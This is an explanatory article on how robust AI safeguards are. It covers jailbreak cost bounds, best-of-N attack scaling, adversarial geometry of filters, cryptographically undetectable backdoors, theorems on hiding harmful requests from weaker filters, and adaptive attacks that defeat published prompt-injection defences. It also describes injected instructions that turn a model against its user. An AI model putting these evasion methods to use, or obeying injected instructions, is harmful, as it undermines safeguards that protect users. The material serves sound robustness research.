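For Claude and GPT, W is zero in every domain, so the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI replaces the zero with 3.0, based on the rule of three, which means an attacker would have to search a third of the pool on average. More generally, if a random search costs T dollars and finds nothing, the 95% lower limit on the average cost of a success is about T/3.

The result is the "over $14,200" that FAR.AI reports. The figure is the same for Claude and GPT in all five domains and for Grok and Gemini in biology, whether or not the attacker screens candidates. This is odd, because the four models have different prices, and the formula should give a much lower figure for an attacker who drops a useless candidate after 8 attempts instead of 103. FAR.AI seems to have applied one common cap, so the figure should not be read as evidence that Grok is as secure as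 Claude in biology, or that Claude and GPT are equally secure.

The calculation by Timm and colleagues gives a lower limit of $14,200, with 95% confidence, on the average cost to attackers of finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists. They state this as the minimum any attacker will have to spend, but a lucky attacker could spend less.

With a success probability of p per candidate, the number of candidates an attacker goes through follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. When p is small, the chance of finishing within a fraction f of the mean is

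P ≈ 1 − e^(−f).

If the true average were exactly $14,200, about 39% of attackers would find a universal jailbreak for less than $7,100 (f = 0.5), and about 10% would find one for less than $1,420 (f = 0.1). 95% would have to spend more than about $730. If 100 people each spent $142 on separate random searches, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%.

FAR.AI's press release gives the cost for the two stronger models as "above $14,200 and rising". This lower limit rises as long as a tester keeps searching and finds nothing, so it depends on the length of the search as well as the strength of the model. Even a perfectly secure model would have had a limit about a tenth as high if FAR.AI had tested it with only 100 random attacks.

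### How judge errors hide real jailbreaks

The rule of three assumes that the tester recognises a success, but FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If its misses are independent, an attack that truly works on 90% of requests has a measured success rate of

0.90 × (1 − 0.236) ≈ 0.69,

which is below the 75% needed to count as universal. With 72 requests, such an attack would still reach the bar by luck about one time in six. So if universal jailbreaks of this strength existed on Claude or GPT, the search would have recognised only a sixth of those it drew, and the upper limit on their share would be nearly 2% instead of 0.3%. To score 75% on average, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests.

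The judge misses one third of successful attacks in biology, so even an attack that always worked would score 67% on average and would reach the threshold for a universal jailbreak only about 8% of the time. The judge's errors may therefore have contributed, along with the extra filters, to the failure to find universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok and Gemini.

However, the judge's misses are unlikely to be independent. In biology, 10 of the expert tester's 500 attacks passed the bar on the older Grok 4.3. If only 8% of perfect attacks passed, those 10 would imply well over a hundred perfect attacks among the 500, which is hard to believe. The judge more likely scores some kinds of answer well and others badly. It may then miss almost none of the successes of an attack that leads to clearly written answers, while an attack that leads to answers in an unusual format might never count as a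 success, however often it works. The biology figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 60 real jailbreaks, with a 95% interval from 23 to 46%.

We don't know how often the judge misses jailbreaks on the stronger models. FAR.AI's team checked 100 randomly chosen responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are earlier models than those at the top of the leaderboard. The team first labelled five of the GPT-5.5 responses as jailbreaks, all of which the judge had missed. On a second, blind reading, reviewers decided that none was a jailbreak. This left no jailbreaks on either model from which to calculate a miss rate.

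The second reading covered only the 84 of the 600 responses on which the judge and the first label disagreed. It could therefore reduce the judge's measured error rate but not increase it, since nobody rechecked the responses on which the two agreed and might both have been wrong. The overall miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%.

Timm and colleagues accept that their data may contain more jailbreaks than they report, but argue that the comparison between models still holds because the judge's error rates were similar. The rates were similar for Grok 4.3 (23.0%) and Gemini (24.7%). For Claude and GPT, the argument depends on the 200 checked responses, which contained no real jailbreaks. By the rule of three, the share of successful attempts on each earlier model is therefore likely below about 3%. This is good evidence that the judge did not miss jailbreaks on a large scale, but it can't rule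 out a few reliable attacks among thousands of failures.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

An attacker who fails can send the same request again. FAR.AI appears to have tried each attack once per request in its main test, so an attack that worked half the time on every request would have missed the 75% bar. Someone who sent each request three times would succeed on 88% of them.

ASR@N measures how often at least one of N attempts succeeds, but measuring it directly for large N takes many samples. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for predicting it from a smaller test in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.

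They start from the fact that some requests are easier to get through than others. Let θ be the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds. Feng and colleagues assume that the values of θ across a set of requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1).

N independent attempts at one request all fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives

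1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, the second fraction is close to N^(−α), and so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α).

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, which makes the constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) about 1.69. The predicted success rate is 1 − 1.69 × 0.158, or 73%, after 100 attempts and 1 − 1.69 × 0.063, or 89%, after 1,000. The approximation gives a negative number for a single attempt, but the exact formula reduces to α/(α+β), which is 9%. A model that refuses 91% of attacked requests in an ordinary test would therefore comply with 89% of them if an attacker could make 1,000 attempts at each.

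If every request had the same 9% chance of being broken on each attempt, only about one request in 14,000 would remain unbroken after 100 attempts. The real share of broken requests rises more slowly because the easy ones are broken early and the resistant ones remain. In this example, it takes about 6,600 attempts to break 95% of requests.

The number α describes how many very resistant requests there are. When it is small, many values of θ lie close to zero and extra attempts help only slowly. When it is large, the success rate climbs quickly. (The paper puts this the wrong way round in one passage, but its formula is clear.)

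Feng and colleagues tested the prediction on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with three automated attack methods, two target models and two judges. They ran each of the 12 combinations 10,000 times per request to get a reliable value for ASR@1000, then tried to predict that value from only 100 attempts per request. Their preferred version starts from the measured rate at n attempts and uses the fitted α only to extend it:

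ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

The abstract gives an average error of 1.66 percentage points, but the introduction gives 1.25. The paper's 12 individual errors average 1.66, so that appears to be the right figure. The largest error was about 6 points.

The baseline method was off by 12 points on average. It takes the observed success rate for each request as the true one, so it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. By the rule of three, 100 failures show only that θ is probably below 3%, and a request with θ = 1% would almost certainly break within 1,000 attempts. Most of the improvement over the baseline comes from allowing for a nonzero θ when no successes are observed.

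Comparing attacks on a single attempt can also be misleading. On GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly changes spelling and capitalization began well behind one that uses a specially trained model, but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the same judge rated the random method successful on 93% of requests and the trained one on 75%.

The formula has a built-in pessimism. A beta distribution contains no requests with θ exactly equal to zero, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% in the end. If a filter blocks some requests every time, the prediction will be too high. Feng and colleagues give a version for this case, in which a share π of requests can never succeed:

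ASR@N = (1 − π) · (1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)).

If 10% of requests can never succeed (π = 10%), then with α = 0.4 and β = 4 the success rate after 1,000 attempts is 80% instead of 89%, and it never goes above 90%. π is hard to estimate because a request with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so a small test can hardly distinguish it from one that never succeeds. Nine of the predictions for the 12 combinations that Feng and colleagues tested were too low, so overprediction was not the main problem there. But the targets were GPT-4.1-mini and an open-weight Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and a hosted model with strong filters is more likely to have requests that never succeed.

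While missed jailbreaks make universal attacks look weaker in FAR.AI's count, false alarms make repeated attempts look stronger here, because one false alarm is enough for a request to count as a success. If a judge wrongly reported success in 2.3% of failed attempts, the rate in FAR.AI's sample, and its errors were independent, it would report at least one success on 90% of requests after 100 attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Feng and colleagues treat the judge as part of what they measure, so their θ includes its false alarms, which may explain part of the steady climb towards 100%.

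The fitted values apply only to one combination of attacker, target and judge, and to one set of requests. Across the 12 combinations, α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, and the beta distribution passed a test of fit in 9 of them. Changing only the judge lowered the measured ASR@1000 of the random method on the Llama model from 98% to 88%. A developer can't use an α from one attack to predict how a model will respond to a different attack.

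The formula is also uninformative when a test finds no successes, because the best-fitting α shrinks towards zero and the prediction is 0% for every N. To learn more, a tester needs to measure how close the model came to failing.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Anyone who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to write a particular harmful text, even if it didn't, by multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens. One prompt might give a harmful answer a one-in-a-billion chance and another a one-in-a-million chance. Sampling would show a refusal for both, but the second prompt is closer to causing a failure.

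*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such probabilities to predict what will happen when a model receives far more queries than its developer tested. The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The largest values in a sample often grow in a regular way as the sample gets bigger, so one can fit the upper tail and extrapolate to larger samples.

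For a probability p, their method uses the score

x = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. If the tail has the expected shape, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above x falls roughly in a straight line as x increases. The tester fits this line to the highest scores in the sample and reads off the highest score to expect in a much larger one.

An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow with the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful text, a score of −2.63, and the highest score rises by 0.5 with every tenfold increase in queries. After a million queries, the expected highest score is −1.13, which means the worst query has about a 5% chance of producing text that nobody would have seen in testing.

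Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts over up to three orders of magnitude, for behaviours that include help with dangerous chemical synthesis. Like the rule of three, these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, so they are better suited to predicting accidents and ordinary misuse at scale than the success of an attacker who invents a new kind of prompt. They also require the model's probabilities, which a developer has but an outside tester of a hosted model often lacks.

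A tester with full access to a model can also use its internal states. Wu and Hilton (2024) study this approach in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They try to estimate how often a small language model, given random inputs from a precisely defined source, will produce a particular output that is too rare to measure by sampling.

One approach they test is importance sampling. The tester deliberately draws inputs from a different distribution q, in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for having done so:

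P(rare output) = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) if input x produces the output, otherwise 0],

where p(x) is the probability of x under the original source. If the output appears in 10% of the draws from q, and those inputs are on average 100,000 times less likely under p, the estimate is one in a million. A few thousand draws can be enough for a probability that would otherwise need many millions.

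The other approach, activation extrapolation, needs no example of the failure. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the internal numbers that determine its output and fits a probability distribution to them. The tester then calculates how much of that distribution would produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton found that both approaches did better than plain sampling, and that importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation.

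Importance sampling searches for inputs that cause the failure, so if the search finds none, the estimate is zero and the tester, as with the rule of three, has no observed failures to work from. Activation extrapolation could in principle detect a failure that no search has found, but its estimate depends on the shape of the fitted distribution far beyond any data. Wu and Hilton could check their estimates because their models were small enough to run on an enormous number of inputs. That check would be impossible with a large model and a much rarer failure.

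## Why can a filter survive random search and still be easy to fool?

A random search measures how common a filter's failures are. An attacker who knows how the filter works needs only one failure and cares about how far it is from their input. In a space with many dimensions, failures can be extremely rare and still lie very close to an input. A linear filter is the simplest example.

Suppose that the filter turns each input into a list x of d = 10,000 numbers and calculates a score,

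s(x) = w · x + b,

where w is a list of 10,000 weights and b is a constant. It blocks the input if the score is above zero. An attacker starts with a blocked input and can move it by a step of length ε in any direction. A step directly against w lowers the score by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and no other step of that length lowers it as much. A step in a random direction changes the score by only about

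ε‖w‖/√d = ε‖w‖/100,

and raises it as often as it lowers it. This is because only one direction affects the score, and a random step spreads its length over 10,000 perpendicular directions.

Now suppose the blocked input has a score of ε‖w‖/10. The effect of a random step is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ε‖w‖/100, so a successful step has to be a ten-standard-deviation event, which has a probability of about 10^−23. At a billion random steps a second, finding one would take about 4 million years on average, while an attacker who knew w would need only a single step a tenth as long.

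If the filter reveals its score, an attacker can work out w without being told it. Each random step gives one linear equation in the 10,000 unknown weights, so the starting score and 10,000 random steps are normally enough to solve for w exactly. Random search fails here because it discards the scores. A filter that returns only "blocked" or "allowed" reveals less information per query, but an attacker who uses those answers to locate the boundary still needs far fewer than 10^23 queries.

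### Random noise and worst-case noise

Researchers first studied this gap in image classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to cause an error. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) quantified the difference, including for attackers who are only partly guided.

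Let r* be the smallest change that makes a classifier alter its answer. Now restrict the attacker to a random subspace of m dimensions, meaning m random directions that the attacker can combine freely, and let r_S be the smallest change that works within it. For a linear classifier, with high probability,

‖r_S‖ ≈ √(d/m) · ‖r*‖.

When m = d, the attacker can use every direction, and the two lengths are equal. When m = 1, the attacker has only one random direction, and the required change is on the order of √d times the worst case, though it varies considerably between directions. The approximation becomes close once m reaches a few hundred.

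The same relationship holds for a curved boundary, up to constant factors, if the boundary bends gently enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure the bending by the size of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. The proof requires a flatter boundary as m/d gets smaller, and the flattest for purely random noise.

They tested the formula on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images for each. The average measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction for subspaces ranging from the whole space down to a hundredth of its dimensions. On a large photograph, where √d is about 400, random noise strong enough to change the classifier's answer was plainly visible. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse noise, which changes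 only a few of the numbers in the input.

Intermediate values of m are the most relevant to safeguards, because most attackers have partial knowledge. If the attacker in the linear example can find the best direction within a random subspace of 100 dimensions, a hundredth of the total, the formula gives a distance of ten times the worst case of ε/10, which is ε. A step of length ε in that direction has about an even chance of success, compared with 10^−23 for a random step.

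### From an error rate to a distance

A tester usually knows how often random noise causes errors but not how far away the boundary is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) connect the two in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They take an input that the classifier gets right, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each of its d numbers, and record the share μ of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong.

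If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance D, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, so the chance of an error is μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for D gives

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Noise moves the input farther as the number of dimensions, d, grows, even though d doesn't appear in this formula. A typical noisy copy lies σ√d from the original, which is 100σ when d = 10,000.

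| Error rate in noise | Distance to a flat boundary | How much closer than a typical noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 43 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09σ | 32 times |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 21 times |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 17 times |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03σ | 14 times |

A classifier can make only one error in a million noisy copies of an input and still have an error 21 times closer to that input than the copies the tester tried. Making errors a thousand times rarer moves the boundary by only one or two σ. To push the boundary out to 100σ, a developer would have to reduce the error rate to about 10^−2174.

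In an example from Ford and colleagues, a model labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". A typical noisy copy was at a distance of 31.4 from the original, but the formula put the nearest poodle error at 0.246, and a search guided by the model's internals found one at 0.189. When the search accepted any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, which no one could have predicted from the rate of poodle errors.

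Real boundaries aren't flat, but a flat boundary keeps errors as far from the typical noisy copy as a given error rate allows. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever shape the set of errors has. This bound applies to distance from the noisy copies, not from the original input, which may be further from the boundary. Ford and colleagues found a case of this in a classifier of handwritten digits, where training had made the classifier more resistant to small changes without reducing its errors in noise.

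Finding errors in noisy copies of an input therefore implies that other errors are nearby, but finding none doesn't imply that errors are far away. If the boundary is flat, the rule of three gives a minimum distance. With 95% confidence, the boundary is at least 2.75σ away if 1,000 noisy copies produce no errors, and at least 4.53σ away if a million produce none. If the boundary isn't flat, there is no minimum, because the errors could form a thin spike that almost touches the input but that noise would hardly ever hit.

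Random testing is still useful for catching weak defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that others had shown to work only by obstructing the usual search for errors. None of them made the classifier more accurate on noisy inputs, so a random test, which takes little compute, would have raised doubts about them from the start. This fits FAR.AI's experience with Grok and Gemini, where random attacks and expert attacks succeeded in much the same domains. Failures found by random search are good evidence that a guided search would find more.

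### How much of this applies to prompts?

Knowing the weights helps an attacker even though text is made of separate words, so that they can't move a prompt a distance ε against w. Suppose a text has 100 places with ten possible wordings at each, and a linear filter adds up a contribution from each place. If the contributions are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the scores of randomly worded texts have a standard deviation of √100 · s = 10s. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the lowest-scoring wording at every place. This lowers the score by about 1.54s per place, or 154s in all, which is more than 15 standard deviations below the average.

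With only four such places, the text would have 10,000 versions, and a tester could try them all. The gap between random and guided search therefore depends on how many things an attacker can vary independently. It is also smaller in practice than in the example, because rewordings are rarely equivalent and one that lowers the score may spoil the request.

FAR.AI's generator can produce roughly 10^8 combinations, so if one of them is a universal jailbreak, each draw has at least about a one-in-10^8 chance of finding it. The figure of 10^−23 therefore can't apply to this search. A structural attack is more likely to be missing from the generator's combinations than to be an extremely rare one among them.

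Filters are also not linear in the text. The simplest activation probe is a linear function of the model's activations, like the filter above, but the attacker controls only the text. The model turns that text into activations through a long non-linear calculation, and there may be no usable text that moves them in the right direction. The evidence for gently curved boundaries comes from image classifiers, and a text filter's boundary may bend more sharply. If so, the direction that lowers the score most at one point may not lead to text that passes the filter. That would make a guided search harder, but the failures would still exist.

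The largest difference is that prompt searches don't use uniform noise. Most of FAR.AI's building blocks were techniques that people had already found to work on some model. In the linear example, a step at 84 degrees to the ideal direction, almost perpendicular to it, is enough to get past the filter. A technique therefore needs only a slight tendency in the right direction to turn a practically impossible bypass into an ordinary one, so a failed search with human techniques is better evidence of robustness than a failed search with noise.

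But developers know the same techniques and can train their filters on them. This is likely to make the filters better at blocking the kinds of prompts the search tries, with less effect on other attacks. The search found no universal jailbreaks on Claude and GPT, but we can't tell from this whether their safeguards are strong in general or only against this family of attacks.

The numbers in the geometric results, including the factor √d, should therefore not be used to describe a prompt filter, but two conclusions still hold. A filter that rarely fails on random draws may still take little effort to fool with a guided attack, and partial knowledge of the filter can help an attacker more than an enormous number of extra draws.

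### Planted weaknesses that no efficient search can detect

The failures described so far are accidents of training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies failures planted on purpose. A company pays an outside firm to train a classifier, and the firm secretly adds a backdoor and keeps a key. With the key, the firm can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives whatever answer the firm wants. In the paper's example, a bank buys a classifier for loan applications, and the dishonest firm sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

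Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They prove two main theorems, which differ in what the distinguishing algorithm has access to.

The theorem for black-box access covers every training method. It relies on the same assumption as most of modern cryptography, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they exist, a dishonest trainer can tamper with any classifier in a way that no efficient examiner can detect by querying it.

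The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The tampered classifier behaves normally unless an input carries a valid signature, so finding an input on which it misbehaves is as hard as forging a signature. At a common level of security, forgery takes about 2^128 steps (3 × 10^38). Even someone who had seen many altered inputs couldn't make a new one without the key.

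An examiner who could read the classifier's code might notice the signature check, even without being able to trigger it. The theorem for white-box access describes a backdoor that avoids this problem, but only for a much narrower class of models. It covers random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random, and it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. These look random to any efficient examiner but contain a hidden pattern, and the key is a small change to the input that exploits it. This backdoor is less secure for its owner, because anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can reuse the change.

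These theorems limit what testing can achieve. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers. If a dishonest trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, no efficient test could distinguish the resulting classifier from a robust one, even though every input could be changed slightly to fool it. No efficient examination of a finished classifier could then confirm that it was robust.

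A user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, for example by averaging the classifier's answers over noisy copies of each input. This works only if the noise is larger than the change the key-holder makes. Further training is less reliable because Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can build a network that ordinary gradient training leaves unchanged.

The theorems assume a dishonest trainer, so they don't show that an honestly trained filter contains undetectable weaknesses. Anyone who searches may find the weaknesses that arise naturally. The theorems matter more to a company that buys a filter or downloads one from a source it can't check. Researchers are still investigating how far the theory extends. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) concerns modern neural networks, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) concerns backdoors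 that an attacker plants through the training data.

### When a filter has less computing power than its model

A second theoretical limit applies even when no one has tampered with the filter. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a filter that checks prompts before they reach a language model and has much less computing power than the model. This is the usual arrangement because a large filter would be slow and expensive. The peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), mentions that Meta's largest Llama Guard filter has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

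The theorem starts with any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. It then proves that there is a language model, and a way of generating adversarial prompts about as fast as innocent ones, such that

- the adversarial prompts cause the model to produce harmful output, and
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish them from the innocent prompts.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to make but takes a set number of steps to solve, and the steps must be done in order, so using more computers at once doesn't help. Cryptographers have had a candidate since 1996, though nobody has proved that it can't be solved faster.

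The proof hides a harmful request in a puzzle, placed where an innocent prompt would have only random variation. The model has time to solve the puzzle and recover the request, but the filter does not, and without solving it the filter can't detect that a request is there. The innocent prompts have to be varied because, if there were only a few, the filter could allow those and block everything else.

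The formal theorem covers only filters that are much faster than the model. If the model takes t steps per token, the filter's running time must grow more slowly than t^c, for some constant c below 1. A filter that always gets a fixed share of the model's computing power, even 1%, falls outside the theorem when t is large. The theorem doesn't establish that the same kind of puzzle would defeat such a filter, though the puzzle may well work. However, computing power here means sequential steps. A filter may read a prompt once, while a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens that each depend on the previous ones, so the two can differ much more in sequential steps than in size.

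The theorem proves only that "there is a language model" for which filtering fails. For the proof, Ball and colleagues build a model that looks for concealed requests and carries them out, but behaves exactly like an ordinary model on almost all innocent prompts. They admit that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that a filter imposed from outside, by someone who can't inspect the model, should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This argument is convincing for a regulator who wants a single filter for all systems, but weaker for a developer who wants to protect one known model and can study its behaviour.

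Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any filter-based system, which is more than the theorem proves. However, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) suggests that the gap matters in practice, reporting that it leaves unmodified commercial systems vulnerable.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested filters around several models with an increasing number of queries. For every model, the measured rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero. But they identified harm by keywords, and harmless text containing those words could produce the same plateau on its own.

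Ball and colleagues also prove stronger results for models that cooperate with the attacker. If the model and attacker share a secret key, no efficient filter can recognise the harmful prompts, even one with more computing power than the model. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, provided the filter can make only limited edits and the concealed request can survive them.

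Ball and colleagues prove that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. However, the proof uses a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access, and that may take far more computation to evaluate than either has. That measure fits outputs whose consequences nobody can foresee, such as a complicated business plan with a hidden flaw. The researchers point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a filter that catches plainly written instructions for making a weapon.

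Both versions conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The peer-reviewed one adds that an auditing body should have access to a model's internals, such as its weights. Developers have less drastic options for preventing misuse. One is an activation probe, which uses the results of the model's own computation and so isn't the separate, weaker filter of the theorem. Another is to use a second copy of the model as the filter. Ball and colleagues object that nobody would need the original model if an equally powerful filter were trustworthy. Their objection makes sense if the model itself is under suspicion, but a second copy is a reasonable, though expensive, check on users.

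### What a weakness costs to find

Developers can reply that a weakness matters only if someone has the resources to find it. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports an argument, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that every set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it. It adds that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find that prompt. In traditional software, finding and using a previously unknown flaw has often required a state's resources.

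The signature backdoor best supports this reply. Every input to the tampered classifier can have a failure nearby, but only the key-holder can find these failures, so for everyone else the classifier is as safe as an untampered one. Counting the failures, or proving that they exist, would give a misleading picture of the danger.

The reply doesn't work against the theorem about weak filters, because in that theorem adversarial prompts can be made about as quickly as innocent ones. Whether that helps a real attacker depends on how the deployed model behaves, not on how much searching the attacker must do.

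The cost of fooling the linear filter depends on the attacker's access. At one cent per query, a random search would cost about 10^21 dollars, whereas an attacker who could see the scores would spend about $100, and one who had the weights would need no queries. The attacker also pays only once, because a step against w lowers every input's score by the same amount. The same step therefore gets any request with a similar or smaller margin past the filter, and others can reuse it for free.

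The developer of a hosted filter can make these attacks harder by hiding the scores, limiting queries and closing suspicious accounts. None of this helps if an attacker can obtain the filter's weights and study a private copy.

FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,200 applies only to random search, so it doesn't establish the minimum cost of attacking Claude or GPT. An attacker can choose the cheapest method that works, so they don't have to pay more than random search would cost. The cheapest attack could cost more than $14,200 or much less.

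## What happens when the attack is fitted to the safeguard?

Defences that look strong in published tests often fail once researchers design an attack around how they work. This first became clear with image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The developers all claimed robustness against an attacker with white-box access, but none offered a formal guarantee. Seven of the nine defences relied on obstructing the standard attack. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to these seven, breaking six completely and the other partly.

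### How hidden gradients make a weak defence look strong

The standard white-box attack on an image classifier uses its gradient, a list of numbers that shows how quickly the error would grow as each pixel changes. The attacker changes the image slightly in the direction of the gradient, recalculates and repeats. If the gradient is missing or misleading, the attack fails, and a tester may conclude that there was no error to find.

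That conclusion can be wrong even for the linear filter described earlier, which blocks an input if its score w · x + b is above zero. Suppose that the developer replaces the score with

t(x) = 1 if w · x + b > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The gradient of t is zero everywhere except on the boundary, where it doesn't exist, so an attack that follows it never leaves its starting point. But the boundary hasn't moved, so the filter still blocks exactly the same inputs, and the same small step against w still gets past it.

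Athalye and colleagues found three ways defences did this, sometimes by accident. Some included a calculation with no useful gradient, as in the example. Others added randomness, which made the gradient from one random draw a poor guide to the next. A third group put the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous.

Thermometer encoding, a defence of the first type, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained to label attacked images correctly, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy, so adding the encoding had made a useful defence worse. The classifier had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist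 a stronger one.

The developers' white-box attack was probably not working properly. In their own results, it left their classifier's accuracy at 80%, while images altered to fool a different classifier cut it to 67%. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well as one who knows less. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of the same problem. Random search may find errors that a gradient attack misses, or the attack may do no better when the tester allows larger changes. An attack allowed unlimited changes should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole picture.

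Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Athalye and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero with an attack that allowed for many possible random choices, an approach the defence's developers had dismissed as "computationally impossible".

The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the developers' claims about them. Both defences had modest accuracy under attack. One classified 47% of attacked images correctly, and the other classified 15% correctly when the changes to the images were half as large.

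Athalye and colleagues conclude that an evaluation must include an attack designed after the defence is complete. If the developer changes the defence, the tester has to adapt the attack again. They also recommend scoring each input by the attack that works best on it. If one attack fools a classifier on half of the images and a second fools it on the other half, each has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who can choose between them always succeeds. FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks would similarly leave out two attacks that each worked on a different half of a domain's requests, because each would miss the 75% threshold, even though together they would cover the whole domain.

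### Twelve language-model defences, tested again

This mistake is easy to repeat with language model safeguards. Text consists of separate tokens, so gradients only roughly indicate which words to change, and attackers can't see a hosted model's gradients at all. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers tested defences either on fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose automated attacks not adapted to the defence. They consider this worse than how image classifiers were tested a decade earlier.

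A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked twelve published defences, using the type of attack they thought most likely to work against each one. Most of the attacks were automated searches that proposed an input, scored the result and used the score to improve the next proposal. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated searches sometimes find inputs that score well without defeating the defence.

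Ten of the twelve defences were designed against prompt injection. Unlike in a jailbreak, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. The main benchmark was AgentDojo, in which a model uses software tools to carry out office and travel tasks. The table compares the success of the benchmark's fixed attack and the adaptive attacks.

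| Defence | What it does | Fixed AgentDojo attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction | n/a | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | n/a | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | n/a | every case |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 5% | 96% |
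| Protect AI Detector | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a hidden test task still works | n/a | every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

The AgentDojo figures are for defences around Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. Nasr and colleagues tested the four defences marked "n/a" on other benchmarks, where this fixed attack doesn't apply. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, such as 2% for MetaSecAlign.

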